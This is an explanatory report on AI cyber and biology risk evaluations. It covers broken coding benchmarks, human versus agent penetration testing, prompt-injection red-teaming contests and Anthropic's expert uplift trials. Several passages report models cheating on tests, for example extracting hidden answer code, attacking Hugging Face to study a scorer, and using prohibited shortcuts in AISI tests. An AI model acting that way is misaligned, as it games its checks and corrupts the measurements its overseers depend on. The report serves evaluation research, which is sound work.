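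Graders seem to do best when the log shows the answer directly. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, one grader reached a kappa of 0.85 on improper file reading, which leaves an entry in the log. The same grader reached only 0.37 on whether a coding agent had followed its instructions, which takes interpretation to judge.

### When the fixed test is wrong

A deterministic check applies its test without error, but the test can be faulty. The best-documented examples come from software engineering. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, and a model solves one if its code passes hidden tests. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

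OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description had left out.

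About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, were faulty. If none of them could be solved fairly, a model that had not seen the answers could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the model's reasoning included details of a later version of the software from its training data. The tests therefore rejected correct solutions and gave higher scores to models that had seen the answers in training.

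Because the engineers looked only at problems that o3 tended to fail, they were unlikely to find tests that let bad solutions pass. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, turned out to have such tests. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation.

An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed the same 286 tasks and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews differed most on tests that let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers saw this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The cheaper, agent-assisted review therefore missed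 many of the faults that inflate scores.

The leading model had passed 80.3% of the tasks in this benchmark. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, it must have passed some broken ones, amounting to at least 10% of the whole set. Others had found problems earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, written the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reports one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records.

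Cyber evaluations can have the same faults. A test that accepts only one route into a system will fail an agent that finds another, which understates the danger. The first audit also shows that expert review before release isn't enough, since three reviewers had passed every faulty problem. Specialists need to recheck a sample of both failures and successes after models have attempted the tasks.

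### One model, three scores

Even with sound tests, evaluators have to decide what to do when a model gets the right result by breaking the rules. In June 2026, the research organisation METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

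METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

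| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers were the same. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

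How to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company that wants software written properly should count it as failure. An evaluator of cyber risk has a harder choice, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is itself a hacking skill. Counting it as failure could hide the ability the evaluation is meant to measure, but counting it as success would give the model credit for a task it didn't do. Recording it as a separate result, with a specialist's description of the skill involved, would avoid both problems.

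Refusals create a similar problem in *SecRespond*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten scenarios, so the researchers averaged its results over the other nine. It came first in detection with 79.0%. Counting the refusals as zero would have lowered its score to 71.1% and put it in eighth place. This difference matters far more than the 0.15-point gap between the graders and the expert.

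### Models that study the scorer

METR's standard rule works only if someone detects the cheating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July, they seemed to do so mainly to understand how the scorer worked. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the scorer is separate from the test. A capable agent may attack it too, and a high score may then show that the attack succeeded.

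Many of the agents involved had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Faulty tasks are therefore a safety problem as well as a measurement problem, since an agent that can't succeed honestly has more reason to look for another way to pass. Checking beforehand that each task has a solution would remove some of that incentive.

Replacing a fixed program with a language model doesn't remove the risk. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, found that people and models can manipulate these graders too. If nobody watches the scoring, the most capable target models are the most likely to corrupt it without leaving an obvious sign. Evaluators can reduce the risk by running the scorer on a separate system and keeping logs that the target model can't change. A security specialist should still read the runs behind any unexpected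 success before the score informs a release decision.

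## Do attack agents find what human security testers find?

In a test on a live network, the best attack agent found more real weaknesses than eight of ten professionals. But it raised more false alarms than any of them and missed a serious weakness that most of them found. Whether agents match people depends on which quality an evaluator cares about: speed (how soon a tester finds a weakness), breadth (how much of the system the tester covers), depth (how far the tester gets after the first break-in), or inventiveness (whether the tester invents a kind of attack that nobody had described before).

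### Ten professionals on a live network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several attack agents test a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional had four days of access, worked up to ten hours and received a flat fee of $2,000.

The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model hands tasks to other agents, and a separate module checks each finding before submitting it. Up to eight of these agents worked at once. One version ran entirely on GPT-5, and the other ran on a mix of 2025 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten hours.

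| Tester | Valid findings | False alarms | Total score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 0 | 111.4 | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 2 | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 5 | 53.2 | $18 |
| OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 3 | 38.6 | Not given |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 0 | 25.4 | About $60 |

The mixed version had the second-highest total score among the 15 testers, human or AI, that found anything. The total score adds points for severity and technical difficulty, and the weights are debatable. But the mixed version also came second on severity alone, and third on both difficulty and number of valid findings, so its high rank doesn't depend on the formula. The professional who beat it had studied the network from outside before the test began.

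The claim about cost is weaker. The paper's abstract mentions ARTEMIS's second place and a price of $18 an hour, but these belong to different versions. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 for a professional, which is based on the average American salary for the job. The $18 version came seventh, and almost half of its reports were false. If the participants worked exactly ten hours, they earned about $200 an hour, much more than either version cost.

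The ten professionals submitted 71 reports, of which two were false. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which seven were false, despite the checking module. In one case ARTEMIS took a web server's "OK" reply as proof that a default password had worked, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. Someone qualified has to check every such report, and the cost per hour does not include that work.

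Together, the professionals found 49 weaknesses. Most were found by only one or two people, and nobody found more than 13. An agent that matches a good professional therefore still misses most of what a group would find. The $20,000 paid to the ten participants would have covered about 21 runs of the expensive version of ARTEMIS. But each version ran only once, so the study can't show whether repeated runs would find new weaknesses or the same ones.

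### What only people or only agents found

Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS works through text commands and had trouble operating the page. It missed this attack, reporting only some minor faults in the same software before moving on.

Both versions of ARTEMIS, however, broke into an old management server that six professionals gave up on. The professionals had found a weakness in a newer server of the same type, but their browsers would not load the older one because its encryption was out of date. ARTEMIS reached it from the command line.

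Both differences came from the testers' tools, and neither shows a gap in security knowledge. Lin and colleagues expect agents that can use a graphical interface to overcome many of ARTEMIS's problems. A professional with more time could have found another way to reach the old server. Lists of weaknesses that only people or only agents can find may therefore go out of date quickly.

A difference in working habits may last longer. The best professionals tended to use one weakness to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS usually reported a weakness immediately and looked elsewhere. This made its search shallower but also broader, because it could follow several leads at the same time. By contrast, one professional noted a vulnerable server that others reported, but never went back to it.

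Lin and colleagues also gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed. It made one attempt at each weakness with each of five levels of hint detail, and found every weakness at least once. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them. That is plausible, but only eight of the 20 attempts succeeded. According to the results table, it found the remote-control weakness when told only which machine to examine, but missed it with the most detailed hint. (The paper's text gives a different pair of successful hint levels for this weakness.) Chance seems to have played a large part, so evaluators should run an agent several times before they conclude that it cannot find a weakness.

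The agent software also affected the results. On the live network, GPT-5 outscored five professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two in Codex and none in CyAgent, a simpler agent. Short capture-the-flag exercises did not reveal this large difference between ARTEMIS and CyAgent, which solved 48.6% and 45.9% of them with GPT-5. Two other agents refused the task and found nothing, although the same underlying models did not refuse when they ran in ARTEMIS. A low score may therefore reflect the agent software and be poor evidence of what the model could do in better software.

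The test was easier than a real attack in that neither people nor agents had to avoid detection. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The test was also shorter than most professional tests, which last one or two weeks, and extra time might help people who like to dig deeper.

Newer models have also helped people find overlooked weaknesses in a working system. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using a range of leading models to search a test copy of their own research platform for weaknesses. AISI reports that they found several real problems, including a previously unknown error in the cloud set-up that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. No separate team searched the platform without AI, so we can't tell how much the models added.

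### A 32-step attack with no defenders

AISI has also tested newer models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI's experts built a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and estimate that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the chain, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026.

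Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over all ten attempts. Three attempts reached step 32 and took over the network, so the other seven must have stopped at about step 18 on average, a little over halfway. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Results were still improving when the models reached the limit on how much text they could process, so a higher limit would probably raise them.

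GPT-5.5 soon completed the attack too. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the success rate at 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

These figures are rough because each version made only ten attempts. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as this one, three successes versus six, would still appear about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence that it was stronger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also distinguishes between versions of Mythos Preview, and points out that many early comparisons used tests on which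 the models were already close to the maximum score.

Models released since then do better still. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the 32-step attack. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, gets about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. The test can't show whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

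The simulation leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. It begins after the attacker has got into the network. As AISI acknowledges, it has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts. At a 30% success rate, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵) if attempts are independent and failures have no consequences. On a defended network, one clumsy attempt might alert the security team and ruin the rest. AISI therefore concludes only that the April version could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

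The simulation also doesn't compare agents with people directly, since the 20 hours is an estimate. It measures depth better than the university test, which rewarded testers for spreading their effort over many machines. But the experts who built the simulation made sure that a route to the end existed, whereas a professional facing an unfamiliar network has to find out whether there is one.

### Why automation won in Crucible

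The evidence on attacks against AI models' safeguards, rather than networks, seems at first to conflict, because one large study favours automation and another favours people.

Crucible is a public collection of puzzles run by Dreadnode, the security company whose attack agent was tested against Llama Scout. Participants typically have to make a protected AI system reveal a secret string, and a program checks whether they have succeeded. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants at 30 puzzles. Participants who used automation on a puzzle eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

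Participants set up the automation themselves, so the study compares people with and without automated tools rather than people against independent agents. Only 347 cases involved automation, and in 187 of those the participant also worked by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones.

The two groups also made very different numbers of attempts. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 with automation and 8.0 by hand. They describe these as averages per session, but the figures add up to the study's total only if they are averages per case. If so, about 5% of the cases account for three-quarters of all attempts.

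The way the researchers classified sessions widened this difference. They first labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests and manual if it had ten or fewer, then used a statistical classifier and two language models to help sort the less obvious sessions. Someone who tried a puzzle four times out of curiosity and left would therefore usually count as a manual failure, while someone who made thousands of attempts would count as automated. The researchers acknowledge that they probably mislabelled some manual sessions too.

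People also chose whether to automate. Mulla and colleagues suspect that people were more likely to automate hard puzzles, which might distort the comparison. Any such bias seems to have had little effect overall, judging by their figures for individual puzzles. If the automated cases had succeeded at the manual rate for each puzzle, their overall success rate would have been about 48%, almost the same as the actual manual rate.

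The kind of person who automates probably matters more. Writing a script takes programming skill and persistence, which would also help a participant who worked by hand. By contrast, 41.1% of all participants never solved a puzzle. A security team therefore can't use the gap of 22 percentage points to estimate how much its own testers would gain from automation.

Self-selection also affects the speed results. Successful participants took a median of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, but anyone who can solve a puzzle in two minutes has no reason to write a script, so the quickest solutions end up in the manual group.

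Puzzles like these suit automation because the program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. One automated session obtained the secret string on its 614th attempt, and nobody had to read the 613 failures. Tests of biological safeguards, for example, usually lack an immediate signal of success, so an automated attacker has to rely on a fallible grader.

### Why people won the contest

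*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested defences meant to stop an AI assistant from following instructions that an attacker hides in the emails, files or web pages it reads. More than 500 people attacked the defences in an online contest with cash prizes. The researchers also ran an automated search, in which a language model revised its attacks in response to feedback.

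People and the adaptive search attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, and the search succeeded in 69% of them. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none, so the search was far more informative than the fixed set.

However, the 100% figure is for the human testers as a group. Up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, whereas the search had one run of at most 800 queries. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 99%. Nasr and colleagues believe that the search would also do much better with several independent runs.

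The results for individuals are much closer to the search's. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People spent more effort on some scenarios than on others, so even this comparison is approximate.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because the side that put in more effort won in both. In Crucible, participants with automation made about 59 times as many attempts per puzzle as those without it. In the contest, hundreds of people competed against a single automated run. Neither study shows which side would win if both had equal time or money.

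The contest is still good evidence against relying on one automated run. To an evaluator who used only the search, nine of the 29 scenarios would have seemed secure even though someone could break them. The evaluator could have fixed this by inviting more people, and perhaps by running the search again from different starting points.

### Speed, breadth, depth and inventiveness

| Comparison | What it mainly measures | Main obstacle to a wider conclusion |
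|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, university network | Breadth, and some depth | Ten hours, with defenders who let the attacks through |
| AISI, 32-step attack | Depth | Experts laid the route in advance |
| Mulla and colleagues, Crucible | Persistence, and some speed | Participants chose whether to automate |
| Nasr and colleagues, contest | Breadth of attack ideas | A crowd against one automated run |

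None of these studies measures inventiveness directly. Lin and colleagues' points for technical difficulty come closest, but a difficult attack can still be familiar. Nasr and colleagues reviewed the attacks from their automated search and noticed no completely new strategy. They didn't review the people's attacks for this, so the contest doesn't show that people won by being more original.

Some of the progress in automated attacks comes from larger catalogues of techniques. Dheekonda and colleagues give their agent more than 450 ways to alter an attack, and say that it cuts weeks of work to hours. A larger catalogue should make testing faster and broader, but an agent that only chooses from it will miss any attack that nobody has added.

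Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to automate more of the thinking in *Agent Hacks Agents*. Their system proposes an explanation of why an attack on an AI agent should work and keeps it only if repeated tests support it. It produced 117 explanations, which the researchers grouped into eight families. In new test cases, with one attack allowed per case, attacks based on these explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best rival automated method.

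An explanation that works in new cases is more useful than a single successful attack, because the developer can use it to work out what to repair. But it isn't necessarily original. On one of the three sets of test cases, the attacks published with that set did slightly better than the new system (48.6% against 47.6% on Claude Code, and 37.1% against 36.7% on Codex). No human testers took part, so the study can't show whether the system found anything an expert would have missed.

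To compare inventiveness, evaluators would have to give people and agents the same target and budget, then ask specialists to judge which findings were new without telling them who had made each one. Lin and colleagues' study was close to this design, except that its specialists scored difficulty but not novelty.

### The cost of supervision

Attack agents need supervision because they don't always follow the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a series of AISI cyber tests used shortcuts, workarounds or actions that the rules explicitly prohibited. In a sealed simulation this mainly makes the score unreliable, but on a live network it could damage systems that people rely on. Sealing the test doesn't always work either. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that was meant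 to be sealed.

Lin and colleagues had someone watch each agent at all times. The observer could stop the program, shut down the machine or cut its network connection. The university's IT staff also monitored the network, and no agent left the permitted area.

With an observer paid $60 an hour, the cheap version of ARTEMIS costs $78 an hour to run, more than the average professional. The observers in the study were computer science students, who would probably cost less. One observer could also watch several agents. With three, each agent would cost $38 an hour, but the observer may be slower to notice that one has gone wrong.

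## When biologists and automated tests examine the same model, do they agree?

Biologists and automated tests both suggest that Anthropic's recent models could help people make known biological weapons, but they give different impressions of whether a model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. On a sequence-design test, the models perform about as well as leading specialists, while biologists who work with the models describe a fast, well-read assistant with poor judgment. However, none of Anthropic's cards for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reports an automated grader and an expert marking the same biological work, so the difference may come from the tasks rather than the graders.

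### Which tests used biologists

Anthropic gives each model much the same automated biology tests. In two long tasks, an agent plans how to obtain a known virus from start to finish. Anthropic also uses the Virology Capabilities Test and a test in which the model must design DNA fragments that would pass suppliers' security checks and still assemble as intended. To look for early signs that models could help with new weapons, Anthropic uses unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The model must predict how well RNA sequences perform an undisclosed function, then design better ones.

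Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports only automated tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published two months later, gives a single verdict for all its biology tests. For GPT-5.5, the table gives the results of SecureBio's outside test, which used four fixed sets of questions.

| Model | Automated tests | Tests with experts | Who judged the written plans | Experts' conclusion |
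|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Strong on virology and RNA design, weaker on DNA screening | Red-teaming, protocol trial, scenario trial | Red-teamers judged their own plans; outside experts judged the scenario trial; protocol graders not named | Median uplift of 2 out of 4, weak strategic judgment |
| Claude Opus 5 | About level with Mythos 5 | None | Nobody | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Modest gains over Mythos 5 | Red-teaming, planning exercise | Red-teamers judged their own plans; independent specialists judged the exercise | Median uplift of 2 out of 4 in biology, no better than Mythos 5 |
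| Claude Opus 5.5 | Overall verdict only: close to Mythos 5.1 | Not listed in the card's summary | Not listed in the card's summary | Not reported separately |
| GPT-5.5 | Highest virology score SecureBio had recorded | Not part of these four tests | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Where the two kinds of test agree

Mythos Preview's median uplift of 2 means that it gave specific, usable information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it 3, the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it 4, the level of a world-leading one. According to Anthropic, the experts praised the model for condensing weeks of reading across several fields into one session. They also found that it chose complicated plans over simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and built on users' bad ideas instead of challenging them.

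Anthropic treats a median of 2 or more as a meaningful signal that a model has reached its lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons. The automated results mostly agreed with the biologists' assessment. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It got 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22% for expert virologists. The exception was DNA screening, where its designs could assemble properly or pass the checks, but did not reliably do both.

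For the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, Anthropic looks for a score of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and at least three of them. If a third of all such experts would give a 4, a panel of 13, the smallest that "over a dozen" allows, would have only a 0.5% chance of producing no 4s. The panel was therefore large enough for this rule, provided its members were typical of the field. Only three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, and under the same assumption a panel of three would produce no 4s about 30% of the time.

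On the RNA test, Mythos Preview's average score was in the top quarter of 57 human participants from the leading edge of the American job market, but below the best of them. Anthropic calls this kind of skill necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. The result is consistent with the experts' low opinion of the model's judgment, because a model can be excellent at improving a sequence and poor at deciding which projects to pursue.

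### How a high score can describe a failed protocol

The results appear to conflict most on laboratory protocols. Mythos Preview scored above Anthropic's threshold for notable ability on the automated virology tasks. In the protocol trial, 12 biologists used the same model to write instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, and the best one had two.

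Putting both results on the same scale removes part of this conflict. A protocol with 4.3 critical failures has passed 76% of the 18 checks, which looks similar to a score of 0.81. But the procedure works only if all 18 are right. If the checks were independent and each had a 76% chance of success, fewer than 1% of protocols would pass them all. For a 50% chance of a flawless protocol, the success rate on each check would have to be about 96%. Anthropic's threshold for notable performance in the trial was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures. Under the same assumptions, an average of 1.8 would correspond to flawless protocols only about 15% of the time.

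The automated tasks and the trial involved different work, so this arithmetic can't show that their results agree. It does show that a score with partial credit and a count of fatal errors can give opposite impressions of similar work. An evaluator who reported only the 0.81 would leave out the fatal errors, which matter most to someone following the instructions.

The trial also separated two models with similar scores on the automated tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79 and 0.91, just behind Mythos Preview, but biologists using it made 6.6 critical failures on average. Those using the older Opus 4.5 made only 5.6, though they had four days instead of three, with the same 16-hour limit on working time. With 10 to 12 people in each group, the trial is a rough way of ranking models too.

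Agents working without biologists did about as well as biologists using the model. In five runs, agents using Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures, and each protocol ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the human group. This is some evidence that agent runs could replace the participants in such a trial, which would save much of the cost, but it provides no evidence about replacing the graders.

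Anthropic doesn't specify who graded the protocols. If a language model did, biologists wrote the answers but did not judge them. A grader as lenient as the AI Security Institute's would have missed some critical failures. The trial is therefore much weaker evidence of expert judgment than the scenario trial, where several outside experts graded the plans independently.

### Who judged the plans, and which version they saw

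The red-teamers and the scenario graders reached different conclusions about how workable the plans were. Most red-teamers of Mythos Preview produced a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps. In the scenario trial, ten biologists with no background in weapons or defence used the model to write plans of a similar kind, and the graders found technical gaps in even the best ones. Anthropic concludes that the model multiplies the abilities people already have.

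That explanation is plausible, but the red-teamers rated plans they had helped write, while independent graders rated the plans from the scenario trial. People may be more generous to their own work. Having the same graders rate both sets of plans, without knowing who wrote them, would separate the effect of the writer's expertise from this possible bias.

Experts don't always test the same version of a model that is used in automated tests. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran its automated tests for new weapons on the final version, but the red-teamers mostly used an earlier version without safeguards. That earlier version sometimes refused or underperformed on biology tasks, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses the experts reported were more pronounced in it than in the final version. The company still considers the experts' findings relevant because it saw similar weaknesses in the final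 version, but says the difference between versions modestly reduces its confidence.

The scores are also summarised differently. For Mythos Preview and Opus 5, Anthropic reported the highest automated score from several versions, whereas the experts' figure is a median for one version. Taking the highest of several results favours lucky ones. If three versions are equally good, the best score will average about 0.85 standard deviations above their true level. Reporting the highest score is a sensible precaution when estimating the most a model can do, but it widens the gap between automated results and expert opinion.

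### Why developers still need experts when scores are high

An evaluation is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer show which is better. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic left out the chemical and biological tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had saturated. It also dropped a set of computational biology tasks because of concerns about how it had specified and scored them. Anthropic acknowledges that saturation leaves it relying on more subjective evidence, such as reports from people who use the model.

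Ellison and colleagues studied saturation with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1 and a new model is one unit more able than the last. On a question whose difficulty equals the old model's ability, the chance of success rises from 50% to 73%. On a question four units easier, it rises from 98.2% to 99.3%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the improvement would take about 65 of the harder questions but about 1,500 of the easier ones.

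An average over a whole benchmark can hide the recent gains that Ellison and colleagues found on difficult tasks. If 80 of 100 questions are saturated and the other 20 improve as in the example, the overall score rises by less than six points. Evaluators should therefore report the difficult tasks separately. The connection between those tasks and real-world risk is still theoretical, so a large gain on them doesn't prove a large increase in danger.

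A test can also stop being useful for a safety decision long before models reach the maximum score. Mythos 5.1 scored only 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but Anthropic's threshold for notable ability is the experts' average, which recent models far exceed. The test can still rank models, but it can no longer show that a leading model knows less than a virologist.

When scores are close, even the ranking of models can change with the version of the test's software. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. After Anthropic updated the software to support newer settings, Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%. Anthropic reasonably considers these differences too small to matter. The reversal also shows that a lead of three or four points on this test is weak evidence that one model is better.

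Anthropic warns that the automatic scorer for its DNA screening test may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work biologically. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, but the company isn't confident that differences between models on this test would appear in practice, and it plans to drop the test. The threshold for high concern has also changed, which readers could miss if they see only that a model stayed below it. Opus 5 would have reached the threshold by succeeding against every screening method for a single pathogen, while Mythos 5.1 had to meet all the criteria for all ten pathogens on every method.

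Anthropic also uses experts because its automated tests are short, well-defined tasks chosen to bring out particular skills. These tests may miss how much a model makes ordinary research more productive, or how difficult it is to use in a real laboratory. But the company warns that even researchers who know both fields find it difficult to get the most scientific help out of a model. Experts may therefore underestimate a model they haven't learned to use well.

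### Opus 5: a verdict without biologists

Anthropic relied on automated tests for Opus 5 and did no red-teaming or uplift trials with people, because it had concluded that Opus 5 did not go beyond its strongest model, Mythos 5. But on the automated tests, Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 or did slightly better on several measures. On the RNA test, one of Opus 5's attempts beat the best human participant at predicting the properties of the top sequences.

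Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 5 the weaker model in this area, partly because of a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design, on its own, 30 proteins that would attach to a muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in ranked order. In one run, Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs after giving up on telling the two proteins apart. In another, it delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. Both times it got stuck checking its own work.

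The experiment is probably better evidence about long research projects than another set of short questions would be. However, it had only three runs and included an early version of Opus 5. It compared whether designs were delivered, not whether they worked in a laboratory. Getting stuck in a loop of checks is also different from not knowing the biology. A supervising scientist could have told the model to move on, so its failure when working alone may understate how much it would help a person.

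Anthropic's decision to skip the expert tests was somewhat circular. It skipped them because it thought Opus 5 was no more dangerous than Mythos 5, but the automated tests could not establish that, so the company needed other evidence. A few biologists who had already tested Mythos 5 could have compared the two models directly. This would have cost much less than a full trial and shown whether the model's tendency to get stuck matters when an expert is present.

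### What experts add, and where they disagree

Expert and automated tests of Mythos 5.1 gave slightly different results. Anthropic saw modest gains over Mythos 5 and Opus 5 across its whole set of evaluations, but the biologists who had tested both Mythos models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to Mythos 5 or lower. This doesn't show that either method was wrong, because the difference is small and the experts used a version that may have been weaker than the final model.

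The experts' comments are more useful than their scores. The experts found wrong orders of magnitude, and figures for yields and doses that were guesses. The model almost never invented a citation, but it occasionally misrepresented a real paper's conclusions. An automated grader that checked only whether the reference existed would miss this error, though one with access to the paper might catch it. Noticing that a plan is too ambitious for the available staff and laboratory space takes practical experience, which an expert would have to write into the automated grader's rubric beforehand.

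Human testers also contradicted one another. Anthropic writes in its summary of the evidence that the model extends a user's framing instead of challenging it. But the company's STEM fellows, who joined the red-teaming for the first time, reported that the model pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad. The fellows may have asked better questions, or been less able to notice the bad ideas that the model let through. Having the fellows and the other testers assess the same conversations could settle this.

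These opinions matter more now because Anthropic has changed the higher threshold. The earlier wording required only significant help, and Anthropic admitted that many models already met a literal reading of it because they make people generally more productive. The threshold now is whether a model can replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit. This describes the danger more precisely, but the outcome now depends on comparing the model with such a specialist, which no automated test in the set does directly.

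The wording of the threshold matters for borderline models, since a model can give serious help and still fall below the threshold because it can't replace a leading specialist. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers, and describes its verdict on that model as much less clear than for earlier ones.

Outside critics disagree about the remedy. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* calls for more experts and new automated tests, because slow expert judgments may become impractical as models improve faster. It criticizes Anthropic for disclosing no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although the company gave outsiders access to assess other risks. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the same forum, accepts red-teaming and staff opinion as evidence from a company that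 acts responsibly, but questions whether they could support regulation, since a less careful developer could use the same methods to justify a release it already wanted.

The reviewers also suspect that the RNA test understates what Mythos 5.1 can do. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a text allowance worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that people received two to ten times as many resources. Reporting the model's score with a larger allowance would show whether the limit held it back. If the score rose, the gap between automated tests and experts would widen further, since the experts' opinion would stay the same.

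### Judging whether safeguards withhold usable help

Most of these results describe what models can do without safeguards. Testing the safeguards instead requires judging whether a reply contains enough help to matter. A reply can refuse the request in its first sentence and still give useful information in the next.

Giving every model the same fixed set of prompts, as SecureBio's BioTIER does with 52 models, makes it easier to attribute differences in the results to the models. But a fixed set covers only the requests its designers included, and a developer may improve its model's handling of those without improving much else. An attack agent can try requests outside the set, although its results depend on its grader.

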